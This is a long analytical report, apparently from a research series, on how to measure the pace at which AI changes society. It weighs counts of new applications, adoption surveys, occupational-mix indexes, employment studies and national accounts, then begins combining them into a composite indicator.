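The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which runs the US government's yearly inventory of AI, had to settle such questions. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) defines a use case as a specific scenario in which an agency develops, buys or uses AI for its work. An agency may report each of 20 everyday uses, such as generating code or first drafts, just once, however many of its offices have it. More than three quarters of the largest agencies gave a chatbot to at least 10,000 employees in 2025, according to FedScoop's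 *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Drafting documents with that chatbot can count as just one use case for an agency, the same as a pilot project with five users.

### What the existing counts include and miss

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes a list of the AI-enabled medical devices it has authorised for sale. *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026) reports that the list had 1,614 entries in September 2026. Yearly authorisations are a better measure of pace than this total. They rose 43%, from 235 in 2024 to 335 in 2025. The average for 2022 to 2024 was 208 a year, so the pace in 2025 was 1.6 times that of this reference period.

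FDA staff find the devices mainly by searching published summaries for AI-related terms, and the agency's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* warns that the list is not comprehensive. A change in how manufacturers describe their products could therefore change the count. The FDA also regulates only some of the AI in health care, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), and hospitals use AI for administration and finance too. According to IntuitionLabs, the update of 4 September 2026 included decisions only up to 29 June, a delay of about two months. The delay can be much longer, and *FDA's Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies* (Lenz, 2025) noted that the FDA did not update the list from September 2024 to July 2025.

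The federal inventory covers more kinds of work but is less consistent. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counts more than 3,600 uses at 41 agencies in 2025, 69% more than in 2024. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) reports a rise of 105%, from 1,757 to 3,611. The 2025 totals agree, but a 69% rise implies about 2,130 uses in 2024 rather than 1,757.

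A good part of the growth came from NASA, which reported 18 uses in 2024 and 425 in 2025. A spokeswoman told FedScoop that NASA's use of AI had not changed much, and that the 2025 figure included research projects the agency had previously left out. Without NASA, the total grew by about 50%. Nearly 60% of the uses whose stage is known were still pilots or in preparation, and about 9% of all entries were uses that agencies had already retired. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies don't report their uses. OMB published the combined figures for 2025 in April 2026.

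Totals can also hide a change in the kinds of AI that agencies use. *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025), by Congress's audit office, GAO, found that 11 agencies reported 1,110 AI uses in 2024, up from 571 in 2023, while uses of generative AI rose from 32 to 282. In an earlier audit, GAO found incomplete or inaccurate entries from 15 of 20 agencies, and two inventories included items that the agencies later decided weren't AI.

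Patents are a poor guide to new applications of AI, although their records are long and tidy. IFI CLAIMS's *AI Patents Break 100,000 Grants Milestone* (2026) counts 107,279 AI patents granted worldwide in 2025, up 83% in three years, or about 22% a year. American grants have fallen about 7% since 2023, while almost every other measure of AI rose. Some of the most important developers rely on secrecy instead of patents. OpenAI filed 27 American patent applications in 2025 and Anthropic 7, against 682 from Samsung, and DeepSeek holds no patents on its technology anywhere. Patent offices also take years to grant a patent, so many of those granted in 2025 describe inventions from before ChatGPT.

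Start-up counts can include applications too early, because investors often fund a company before it has a product. Stanford HAI reports 3,499 newly funded AI companies in 2025, 71% more than in 2024. The figure covers only companies that have raised more than $1.5 million, and it leaves out new products from established firms. It probably also understates China's total (161 companies, against 1,953 in the United States), because the database omits state funding.

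App store figures are available soonest. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) found that about 100,000 new iPhone apps appeared in April 2026, compared with 30,000 to 50,000 a month from 2023 to early 2025. But these counts cover apps of all kinds, including ones that aren't applications of AI in any useful sense, such as a flashlight app written with AI.

| What people count | Latest figure | Growth | When it arrives |
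|---|---|---|---|
| AI medical devices authorised in the US | 335 in 2025 | 43% in a year | Two to ten months late |
| AI uses in US federal agencies | 3,611 in 2025 | 69% in a year | More than three months after the year ends |
| New iPhone apps of all kinds | About 100,000 in April 2026 | At least double since early 2025 | Almost at once |
| AI patents granted worldwide | 107,279 in 2025 | 22% a year since 2022 | Years after the invention |
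| Newly funded AI companies | 3,499 in 2025 | 71% in a year | Often before there is a product |

Someone could get the pace they wanted by choosing the source, such as patents for a low one or app stores for a high one. Averaging the five counts would not help much, since they measure different things.

### How economists have counted innovations

Economists faced these problems long before AI. The *Oslo Manual*, the OECD and Eurostat guide to innovation surveys, counts a product as new only if it differs significantly from the firm's earlier ones and the firm has launched it. In the surveys, firms also report whether the product was new only to them or also new to their market. The "new to the market" test would exclude the rival's near-copy of the hospital program. But firms assess their own products, and a firm that defines its market narrowly enough can call almost anything new.

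Another method counts the innovations that trade journal editors choose to report. Researchers working for the US Small Business Administration read more than a hundred trade journals and found about 8,000 innovations that reached the market in 1982. They graded the manufacturing innovations by importance and classed more than four fifths as modest improvements to existing products. Editors have a reason to ignore the tenth version of something, so this count includes fewer imitations than a company register would.

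A team at George Mason University (2026) has automated a similar search for AI uses in the federal government. Language models screened 12,441 news articles and kept 237, and a credibility check cut those to 122, about 1% of the original number. The software then compares the wording of the remaining entries to find duplicates. It can repeat the search every month. The main risk is that the count reflects journalists' interest in AI as well as the actual use of AI.

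Text can also show which inventions are original. Bryan Kelly and colleagues, in *Measuring Technological Innovation over the Long Run* (2021), compared the wording of each American patent with that of earlier and later patents. Their score is roughly a patent's similarity to later patents divided by its similarity to earlier ones. If two patents both have a similarity of 0.3 to later patents, but one has a similarity of 0.1 to earlier patents and the other 0.3, their scores are 3 and 1, and the first is more likely to be a breakthrough. The same calculation would work on descriptions of apps. It can't score last year's inventions, because the later texts don't exist yet. Until they do, new inventions can only be compared with earlier ones.

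*New Frontiers* (2024), by David Autor and colleagues, uses labour-market data. The US Census Bureau keeps an index of the job titles people report, and a title that appears in one edition but not the previous one indicates a new kind of work. About six in ten people employed in 2018 did kinds of work added to the index since 1940. Trivial novelties rarely get into such an index, because somebody has to be doing the job for a living. But most editions have come out ten years apart, which is far too slow for tracking AI.

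### When AI makes applications cheap to produce

Most new applications are minor. Stanford HAI reports 5.58 million AI projects on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Only 206,880 of them have ten or more stars, a rough sign that other people are interested. The FDA authorised 1,553 of its 1,614 AI devices by a route for products substantially equivalent to one already on sale.

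A raw count can still measure pace if the share of trivial applications stays constant. If 96% are trivial every year, dividing the count by its baseline cancels out that share. Stanford HAI found similar growth in GitHub projects with and without the ten-star filter. The count becomes misleading when the trivial share changes, and that share will probably rise because AI makes software much cheaper to write.

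Demirer and colleagues measured how much of the extra code becomes software that people use. They followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub between 2022 and 2026 and compared each one who adopted an AI coding tool with a similarly active developer in the same calendar week a year earlier. They used the earlier year because many developers who appeared not to use AI in the same year might have been using it privately. The tools ranged from autocomplete, which suggests the next piece of code, to agents that work unsupervised.

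With all the tools together, developers wrote about 17 times as many lines of code and made 180% more commits, which are saved batches of changes. They worked on 50% more projects but published only 30% more releases, the finished versions that users can install. The figure for releases excludes unsupervised agents, which could not publish releases themselves.

The explanation that Demirer and colleagues favour is that people still have to review, test and release what AI writes. In their model, when the output of one stage of production is multiplied by A and human effort stays the same, the output of the next stage is multiplied by

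(θA^ρ + 1 − θ)^(1/ρ)

Here θ (theta) is the weight on output from the previous stage, and ρ (rho) expresses how easily that output can replace human effort. The best fit to the autocomplete data is θ = 0.75 and ρ = −3. Doubling the amount of code (A = 2) multiplies the next stage's output by (0.75 × 0.125 + 0.25)^(−1/3), or 1.43. Using 1.43 as A gives 1.25 for the stage after that. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise the next stage's output by only 59%. They say the model is highly simplified, and agents that take over reviewing as well as writing would weaken the bottleneck.

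More new apps reached the stores. After years of decline, new Android apps recovered from about 42,000 a month in January 2025 to about 60,000 by mid-2026, and new Chrome extensions rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000. But total use of new apps did not rise. Demirer and colleagues added up the ratings or downloads that each month's new apps received in their first three months, and the totals were flat or falling in all three stores. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from 79% to 86% during 2025.

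They infer that few people are using the extra apps. The evidence on total use supports this, but the falling share of popular apps is weaker evidence, because the number of popular apps can still rise if the total grows enough. If new iPhone apps doubled from 40,000 to 80,000 a month while the share with at least ten ratings fell from 21% to 14%, the number of such apps would rise by a third, from 8,400 to 11,200. The pace of new apps over that period would be 2 by raw count, 1.3 counting only apps with at least ten ratings, and about 1 by total use.

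Demirer and colleagues also can't tell whether the new apps are worse or whether people have too little attention to find the good ones. Their app store data leave out software that companies write for themselves, where some of the gains may be. Still, software is the most advanced use of generative AI, and it shows how badly a count of products can exaggerate the pace of change once products cost little to make. Similarly, Reimers and Waldfogel, whom Demirer and colleagues cite, found that AI tripled new book releases on Amazon between 2022 and 2025 while average quality fell.

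### Weighting by users, spending or importance

The obvious correction is to give popular applications more weight. Suppose 100 new AI applications appear in one year, ten with 91,000 users each and ninety with 1,000 each. The next year 200 appear, because the number of small ones has risen to 190.

| | First year | Second year | Pace, with the first year as baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| New applications | 100 | 200 | 2.0 |
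| Users of the ten large ones | 910,000 | 910,000 | 1.0 |
| Users of the small ones | 90,000 | 190,000 | 2.1 |
| Users of all new applications | 1,000,000 | 1,100,000 | 1.1 |

The raw count doubles, while the count weighted by use rises by 10%. Using the weighted count for the hypothetical year changes this component from 2 to 1.1, which lowers the simple average of the four components from 2 to about 1.8.

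Weighting by users has its own drawbacks. It makes this component resemble adoption, so a composite that includes both would partly count the same thing twice. It also undervalues applications that serve few people, such as a device that detects a rare cancer. And because people have limited time, if a better app replaces last year's, total use stays flat however good the new one is.

Data on users are also scarce outside the app stores, although the Department of Energy's *DOE AI Use Case Inventory* now estimates the number of licences for the department's common uses of AI. Other agencies could do the same at little expense, which would correct the worst fault of the federal count.

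Weighting by spending would give more credit to specialised tools, because a hospital pays more for a good diagnostic program than a teenager pays for a photo filter. But free products would get no weight. Stanford HAI cites an estimate that generative AI tools, most of them free or nearly so, were worth $172 billion a year to American users by early 2026. Falling prices would also distort the weights, since an application whose price fell by half while its users increased by half would lose a quarter of its weight. Investment figures are easier to find than sales figures, but much of the money goes to things other than applications. Of the $344.7 billion that private investors put into AI in 2025, 42% went to a category that covers infrastructure, models, research and governance, which are largely things that applications depend on.

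The remaining option is to ask experts which applications matter. The FDA already does something like this through De Novo, a separate route for low- and moderate-risk devices that have no equivalent on the market. By Mesko's count, three of the 163 devices added to the list in its latest year came by this route. Counting only these devices gives a much lower number, but one too small to measure pace, since one more device would have raised it by a third.

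An application can also be new in this legal sense without being important. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Lunde, 2026) found studies of outcomes such as deaths or readmissions for only 0.2% of the devices. For nearly all the others, an expert grading importance would be guessing. A panel's standards can also drift, so that a summary of a legal contract impresses its members in 2023 but no longer does in 2026. The members would have to regrade some old applications every year, mixed in with the new ones, to show that their standards hadn't changed.

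### A counting rule and its faults

Use is the best of these weights for a regular series, because nobody has to judge it afresh each year. A minimum number of users is better than a full weighting by users, since it excludes the trivial applications without turning the component into a second measure of adoption. A workable rule would be:

1. Count products, and date each one to the year when people outside the developer could first use it.
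2. Count only the first product to do a given job for a given kind of user, and leave out new versions, renamed products and near-copies.
3. Keep a product only if it has at least 10,000 monthly users within a year of its launch or, in specialised fields, reaches 1% of the people or organisations it is meant for.
4. Divide the year's total by the average for the reference period, counted in the same way.

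If each of the large applications in the example does a new job and none of the small ones serves a specialised field, the rule gives a count of ten in both years and a pace of 1. With a minimum of 1,000 users, the pace could be as high as 2. Because the threshold affects the result so much, whoever publishes the figure should give it for two or three thresholds. The rule also delays the figure, because a product launched in December 2026 has until December 2027 to reach the threshold.

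Whoever runs the count has to decide what counts as the same job. If "legal drafting" is one job, the category was filled years ago, but if leases, wills and patents are separate jobs, there will be new ones to count for a long time. The counters have to fix the categories in advance and apply them to the reference period as well. They will miss most software that companies build for their own use. Developers who want a particular result could also distort the count by buying users or splitting up their products.

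The most serious fault is that the rule misses new uses of general-purpose assistants. A chatbot that people start using for a hundred new jobs counts once, in the year of its launch. By September 2026 the FDA had authorised no device that uses a large language model, yet anybody can ask a chatbot about a rash. A developer who would once have built a tool for drafting leases may not bother if a chatbot already drafts them well, so the component could fall while AI was spreading into more kinds of work.

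## Measuring how AI spreads and what it changes

When people find new uses for a chatbot they already have, adoption rises but the number of products stays the same. Adoption is also easier to survey than novelty, because firms and households can say whether they use AI. Researchers now run these surveys often enough to calculate how fast adoption is changing, though their estimates of the share using AI range from a quarter of American businesses to nearly nine in ten organisations worldwide.

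### Why adoption figures disagree

The US Census Bureau runs the main official survey of AI use, which goes to about 200,000 American businesses every two weeks. In mid-November 2025, 17.3% of businesses said they had used AI in some business function in the previous two weeks. The share was 24.6% by early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, and 25.0% by 1 November.

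Other measures of business use are much higher. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares the Census survey with two of them. Ramp, which handles spending for companies, found that 55.9% of the American businesses in its data paid for AI in September 2026. In a survey by the consultancy McKinsey, nearly nine in ten respondents said their organisation regularly used AI.

Surveys of individuals vary too. Pew Research Center (2026) found that about half of American adults use chatbots, and about a quarter use them daily. Yet PPC Land (2026) reports that 65% of adults in an Edison Research survey had used an AI platform in the past week. The best series on use at work comes from the Real-Time Population Survey, which a group of economists runs every quarter. The St. Louis Fed's *Does generative AI save time at work?* gives the survey's latest figure as 39.2% of employed adults.

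| Who collects it | What counts as adoption | When | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | A business used AI in any function in the past two weeks | Early October 2026 | 24.6% |
| Ramp | A business paid for AI during the month | September 2026 | 55.9% |
| McKinsey | A respondent's organisation regularly uses AI in at least one function | May to June 2026 | Nearly 90% |
| Real-Time Population Survey | An employed adult used generative AI for work in the past week | Second quarter of 2026 | 39.2% |
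| Pew Research Center | An adult uses chatbots, however often | Published June 2026 | About half |
| Edison Research | An adult used an AI platform in the past week | May 2026 | 65% |

The samples explain some of this. More than a third of McKinsey's respondents work at organisations with revenue above $1 billion, and Ramp's data cover only its own customers. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) points out that payment data also miss free tools and AI features inside other software. Payment data also count a subscription in full even if nobody uses it.

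Measured AI use also depends on how firms are weighted. The Census Bureau counts every firm equally, and most American firms have fewer than five employees. Firms with 250 or more make up only 0.9% of the total but employ 56% of workers. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 37% of these large firms use AI. If 18% of the others do, the share of firms using AI is 0.009 × 37% + 0.991 × 18%, or 18%. The share of workers whose employer uses AI is 0.562 × 37% + 0.438 × 18%, or 29%. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports similar actual figures for the end of 2025, with 18% of firms using AI, or 32% when weighted by employment.

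But a survey of executives by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, also weighted by employment, gave 78% for November 2025. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, suggests that such gaps are probably caused mostly by differences in sampling and in the unit of analysis. But weighting moves the Census figure by only 14 points, and the two surveys are 60 points apart, so most of the difference must come from something else. Allen's other possible explanations are that businesses take the Census question to mean substantial use, that executives know about uses other staff don't, and that executives feel pressure to say their firm uses AI. Nobody has measured how much each contributes.

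Disagreement about levels of AI use matters less for a measure of pace. Allen reports that 41% of workers used generative AI for their job in November 2025, while only 12% had used it daily in the previous week. Over the preceding year, the first figure grew by 31% of its starting value and the second by 32%, so either would have given almost the same pace. A measure of pace needs a definition that stays the same and a sample large enough to show real changes. Edison Research's figure rose from 52% to 65% in three months, but with about 1,000 respondents in each round, the true rise could easily have been 9 points or 17.

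### When the question changes

The Census Bureau has changed its question about business use of AI twice in a year. It used to ask whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services". *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that the share saying yes rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025. In November 2025 the Bureau began asking about use in any business function, and the figure jumped to about 17%. Between the autumns of 2025 and 2026, adoption rose by about 7 points under the new wording, but joining the two series would make the rise look like about 15.

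No single correction can make answers to the old and new questions comparable, because the change in wording affected some industries more than others. By Allen's figures, it raised reported use by 47% in professional services and by 159% in manufacturing. The Bureau could have asked half the sample the old question and the other half the new one for a few months, which would have given a correction for each industry.

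Because of the break, nobody can check whether an earlier apparent fall in AI use was noise or a real pause. In September 2025, two months before the question changed, the investment firm Apollo published a chart of Census data in which AI use among the largest companies seemed to be falling, from about 14% to 12%. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) updated the chart and found the same group at about 30% in February 2026 and 40% in October.

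The second change came from an executive order requiring federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of AI. Since 19 October 2026 the Bureau has asked businesses whether they use "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note in brackets that this was formerly called AI. The effect seems small so far. The national figure went from 24.6% to 24.2% and then 25.0%. The figure for health care businesses fell by 3 points, but it had moved as much between earlier surveys. The survey has still changed twice in twelve months, once for political reasons, and any composite built on somebody else's survey runs the same risk.

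### Many users, few hours

Adoption rates count a person who once asked a chatbot for a recipe the same as a programmer who uses AI all day. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024) reported the first nationally representative American survey of generative AI use. In August 2024, 39% of adults aged 18 to 64 used generative AI, but it assisted only 0.5% to 3.5% of all work hours. Bick and colleagues later revised that range to between 1% and 5%, and found that use at work had spread about as fast as the personal computer did after its launch.

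Newer waves of the same survey measure both reach and intensity:

| Generative AI at work | Third quarter of 2024 | Second quarter of 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employed adults who used it in the past week | 28.2% | 39.2% | 39% |
| Work hours in which it helped | 4.1% | 6.3% | 54% |
| Work hours it saved | 1.6% | 2.2% | 38% |

Hours of use grew faster than the number of users, so the average user was relying on AI more, but the time saved per user did not grow. Dividing the share of work hours saved by the share of people using AI gives 5.7% at the start and 5.6% at the end, or roughly two and a quarter hours of a 40-hour week if users work average hours. The whole increase in time saved came from growth in the number of users, during two years in which AI systems improved greatly. Perhaps new users apply AI to less valuable tasks and lower the average, hiding gains among experienced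 users. Users' reports of how much time they saved are also guesses.

Weekly users grew by about 21% a year over this period and hours of use by about 28%, so measuring intensity rather than reach gives a somewhat higher growth rate. Hours are the better measure for a composite because they keep growing after everybody has tried AI once.

Revisions can distort the measured change more than that choice does. In *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* (2025), Bick, Blandin and Deming report that overall use rose by 10 points in a year, to 54.6%. That implies about 44.6% in 2024, but they first published a figure of 39% for that year. Subtracting the old figure from the new one would give a rise of more than 15 points instead of 10.

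Asking workers about specific tasks shows how unevenly people use AI within the same job. For *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) gave workers a list of up to ten tasks typical of their occupation and asked which ones they did with AI. More than 20% of workers used AI in four out of five occupations, but more than 70% used it in only one in six. No single task had more than 70% of workers using AI for it. The researchers call this use "widespread but shallow", and think it will deepen because people who learn to use AI for one task tend to try it on others.

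AI companies have far more data on use than any survey collects, but their data are hard to match to users' occupations and leave out people who don't use AI. Bick and colleagues compared their survey with published classifications of Claude, ChatGPT and Copilot conversations, and no two of the four sources agreed closely (every correlation was below 0.4). One reason is that the software that sorts the conversations usually has no information about the user's occupation. It classifies more than 15% of ChatGPT conversations as editing written material, a task that belongs to the occupations of only 2.4% of workers. That category includes both a lawyer polishing a contract and a scientist polishing a paper.

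Brookings' *Counting AI* proposes to use company data more simply, by adding up how much text and other output AI systems produce. Providers already count the tokens they charge for. They would convert these into a common unit and report totals by industry and region, without naming customers. The resulting "AI Intensity Index" could appear almost immediately, without anyone filling in a form. But an agent that works through a problem at length can use a thousand times as many tokens as a short answer without being worth a thousand times as much. A model that did the same work with fewer tokens would lower the index. The index would also miss models that companies run on their own computers, unless those companies reported too.

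### How fast the mix of jobs changes

Adoption figures show that people use AI at work, but not whether their work has changed. Economists can measure one kind of change with a dissimilarity index, which compares the share of workers in each occupation at two dates:

D = ½ × (|change in share 1| + |change in share 2| + …)

The vertical bars mean that falls count as positive numbers. Suppose 50% of workers are in offices, 30% in shops and 20% in care, and that the shares become 47%, 31% and 22%. The changes of 3, 1 and 2 percentage points add up to 6, and half of that is 3. Halving the total avoids double counting, because a worker who moves from an office to a care home is both a loss for one group and a gain for another. A value of 3 means that at least 3% of workers would have to change occupation to turn the first mix into the second. If the average yearly change in the reference period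 was also 3 points, the work component would be 1, as it is in the invented year.

The Budget Lab at Yale, a research group, used this index to compare changes in the American occupational mix over the 33 months after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 with changes over similar periods after the arrival of computers and the internet. Datamation's *AI Hasn’t Dented US Jobs, Yale Budget Lab Study Finds* names the researchers as Martha Gimbel, Molly Kinder, Joshua Kendall and Maddie Lee. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse—for now*, the team's own summary, describes the change after ChatGPT as marginally faster than in the earlier periods. The faster change had begun before ChatGPT, though, so AI may not be the main cause. The share of workers in the jobs most exposed to AI had not fallen either. The lab has since repeated the analysis, and its version of 14 October 2026 still found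 no clear effect on employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

This comparison suggests a value slightly above 1 for the work component if the baseline comes from the internet era. A baseline from the years just before ChatGPT would give a lower value, because the mix was already changing faster by then.

The index compares the mix of occupations on two dates, so if the office workers return the next year, a comparison across both years gives zero, even though 3% of workers moved each year. Sampling errors push the index up, because an occupation that the survey overcounts by chance adds to the total just as a real change would. The index can therefore be above zero in a year when nothing changed. Dividing by a baseline removes this error only if the survey keeps the same sample size and list of occupations.

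Dave Friedman objects, more fundamentally, that occupational categories can't capture changes inside a job. An accountant who spent 2022 filling in spreadsheets and spends 2026 checking an AI's spreadsheets is still counted as an accountant. The Yale researchers accept that their method is coarse and might miss small changes, but say it would detect large ones. The survey of tasks by Bick and colleagues could supply the missing detail, but it began only in August 2025, so it has no baseline from before AI spread.

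### Whether AI caused the change

Even a perfect dissimilarity index would not show why the mix of jobs changed. A hospital-building programme that moved 3% of workers into nursing would change the index as much as AI that moved 3% of workers out of offices. To isolate AI's effect, researchers compare people whose work AI can do with people whose work it can't.

The best-known study of this kind is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), in which Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used the records of ADP, the largest American payroll software company. Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most AI-exposed occupations fell by 16% relative to a comparison group, while that of experienced workers remained stable. Because the 16% is a relative figure, the share of jobs lost can be smaller. If the number of exposed young workers falls from 100 to 92 while the comparison group grows from 100 to 110,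 the relative decline is 16%, but only 8% of the jobs have gone. The result held when the researchers allowed for shocks that hit whole firms and when they excluded technology companies. The decline was concentrated where AI replaces labour rather than assists workers, as one would expect if AI were the cause.

Two papers from September 2026 differ on whether AI has hurt recent graduates' job prospects. *Graduating into Disruption*, a Census Bureau working paper, found that among new graduates from the most AI-exposed subjects, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13%. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, by Fairlie and Wu, found no jump in graduate unemployment in the summer of 2026. Their result held when they compared recent graduates with older ones or with young people without degrees, and when they included people who wanted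 a job but weren't looking for one.

Both could be right. Fairlie and Wu's main comparisons cover all recent graduates. If the most exposed subjects produce a fifth of them, a 5-point fall in that group lowers the overall figure by only 1 point, which is hard to detect in a general survey. Graduates who take worse-paid jobs also don't count as unemployed, and the Census paper traces part of the lost earnings to moves into lower-paying sectors. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) makes a similar point about the whole economy, where AI may be slowing hiring rather than raising unemployment.

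Asking firms directly how AI has affected their employment only partly avoids the problem. In the Census survey for the winter of 2025–26, 2.3% of firms said AI had increased their total employment in the past six months, 2.0% said it had reduced it, and 95.7% reported no change. Tabarrok finds this reassuring, and it is decent evidence against large job losses up to that point. But a firm that replaced two junior posts with two senior ones would report no change in total employment, and managers may not know whether they would have hired more people without AI.

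Exposure scores are predictions about which jobs AI could affect. Bick and colleagues found that they account for between 5% and 53% of the variation in actual use across occupations, depending on the score. Clerical workers, for instance, tend to have high exposure but use AI less than predicted. Studies that group workers by exposure therefore put some workers in the wrong group, which would tend to hide a real effect.

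The makers of a composite can include all change in the mix of jobs and state that AI caused only some of it, or they can include only the change due to AI. The second option makes the number depend on a dispute among economists that may take years to settle, so the first is safer for a regular series. But people will think the first measures how fast AI is changing work, when it also counts changes with other causes.

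### Why national accounts register AI late

*Counting AI* explains why GDP can miss AI's contribution or record it years late, although GDP seems a natural candidate for a composite because it is supposed to cover the whole economy.

The delay comes largely from how accountants treat the work of adopting AI. A firm has to organise its data, retrain staff and redesign its procedures, and most of this counts as an ordinary running cost, although it will bring benefits for years, as a new factory would. Suppose a firm's 100 employees produce $10 million of services a year. In the first year of an AI project, ten of them stop serving customers to prepare the new system, and output falls to $9 million. Two years later the system works, all 100 employees are serving customers again, and they produce $12 million. Measured output per employee therefore falls by 10% and then rises by 33%. If statisticians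 had counted the ten employees' work as a $1 million investment, output would have stayed at $10 million in the first year and then risen by 20%.

Economists call this a J-curve because productivity dips before it rises. In a composite, the firm would lower the economic component in the year when it did the most to adopt AI.

Other contributions from AI may never appear in GDP. When a software company adds AI to a product and keeps the price the same, customers get more for their money, and real output should rise. But software price indexes often change too slowly to reflect the improvement. Free chatbots add nothing directly to GDP, however much time they save at home. Such gaps can be large. Brookings cites an estimate that by 2003 the national accounts were missing about $800 billion a year of American business spending on intangible assets such as software, brands and training.

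GDP also leaves out harms, such as a greater risk of cyberattacks and lost income for writers whose work AI companies used without permission. So the official figures could overstate how much AI has helped people as well as understate it. Unchanged figures are weak evidence that AI has had little effect, but they are no evidence of a large hidden effect, since a useless technology would leave them unchanged too.

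Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI*. Although 69% of firms used AI, nine in ten executives said it had not affected employment or productivity at their firm in the past three years. Executives predicted that over the next three years it would raise productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7%, while employees expected it to raise employment by 0.5%. These forecasts can't be checked before 2029.

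Lags of this length can make an average useless. Suppose capability improves at 3 times its baseline pace for three years and then returns to normal, and that work changes in the same way three years later:

| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Change in work | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Average | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The composite stays at 2 while a burst of progress passes from the laboratories into the labour market, because it combines this year's inventions with the effects of inventions from three years ago. Its makers could instead pair each year's change in work with the capability figure from three years earlier, but then the composite for 2026 would not be ready until 2029. They would also need to know the lag, which is probably much shorter for programmers than for doctors.

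Asking firms about their plans can shorten the wait for adoption figures. The Census Bureau asks businesses whether they expect to use AI within six months, and TechInformed reports on a government study that checked their answers. In 2023 businesses expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14%. At the end of 2025 just over 20% expected to be using AI six months later, and just over 21% were. These results make planned use a reasonable early indicator of actual use. No comparable indicator exists yet for AI's effects on jobs or productivity.

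### What people notice

Another way to avoid waiting for the accounts is to ask people what has changed in their own lives. The Collective Intelligence Project, which studies how the public can help steer AI, runs a survey for this purpose every two months in a range of countries. According to Jackson's *Introducing the Global Pulse Indicators*, the survey asks people how often they notice AI systems, whether they see machines replacing people in their community, and whether they know anyone who has lost a job to automation. It also asks whether their employer expects them to use AI, whether they turn to it for personal advice, and whether they let it act without supervision.

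Some of the survey's first results would be hard to get from economic statistics. Respondents ranked chatbots second to family doctors for acting in their best interest, ahead of faith leaders, civil servants and elected representatives. They also trusted chatbots more than the companies that make them. Fewer than 15% expected profound change in their daily life over the next decade. Even people who thought they would probably lose their job mostly expected AI to improve things like free time and the cost of living.

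The project repeats the same questions, so it can measure the pace of change, and its results are available sooner than employment records. If a growing share of people said their employer expected them to use AI, that would be a fairly direct sign that work was changing within existing jobs, which the dissimilarity index can't detect.

The question about lost jobs is harder to use. Suppose everybody knows 200 people and job losses are spread evenly. If one person in 1,000 loses a job to automation, about 18% of respondents will know someone who did. If one in 100 does, about 87% will. A tenfold rise in job losses would therefore raise the share of respondents who know someone affected less than fivefold, and leave it little room to rise further.

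Respondents also have to decide what caused a job loss, which even economists with payroll records disagree about. If newspapers start to blame AI for redundancies, more people will report knowing someone who lost a job to AI, even if the number of redundancies stays the same. Respondents are just as likely to underreport the effects of AI they never see. Someone whose insurer used AI to turn down her claim may not know it, and so answer that AI has not affected her.

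## Bringing the components to one scale and combining them

Capability growth is measured in ECI points per year, new applications in products per year, and shifts in the mix of jobs as a percentage of workers, so the figures can't simply be added. The makers of a composite have to convert them to a common scale, which statisticians call normalisation, and then choose a rule for combining them. The choice of normalisation method or combining rule can alter which of two years shows faster change.

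### The handbook's steps, applied to a pace

The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) divides the work into ten steps:

1. Define what the composite should measure.
2. Choose the data.
3. Fill in missing values.
4. Check how closely the components move together.
5. Normalise the components.
6. Weight and combine them.
7. Recompute the result under other defensible choices (sensitivity analysis).
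8. Trace the result back to its components.
9. Compare it with other measures.
10. Decide how to present it.

The handbook deals mainly with comparisons between countries, but a measure of pace compares years, and there are few of them. Stanford's vibrancy tool covers 36 countries, while a yearly series on generative AI that starts in 2023 has only three complete years. This makes step 4 difficult, because the OECD advises against statistical analysis of how components move together when the sample is small compared with the number of components.

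More data would not always show whether two components measure the same thing. In an OECD example, an index of firms' readiness for electronic business, the share of firms using the internet and the share with a website had a correlation of 0.88. That alone doesn't show whether the index counted one thing twice or measured two related things. The same question applies to new applications and adoption, and the makers of a composite would have to answer it from what the two components mean.

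Step 1 rules out using investment in AI and the computing power behind it to measure how fast AI is changing society, although these figures are among the easiest to find. Both are inputs, and the OECD complains that too many composites mix inputs with outputs, such as research spending with new products.

### An illustrative pair of years

The example below shows the effects of steps 5 and 6. Its figures are hypothetical and are given as multiples of baseline pace.

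| | Capability | Applications | Adoption | Work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year A | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Year B | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.5 |

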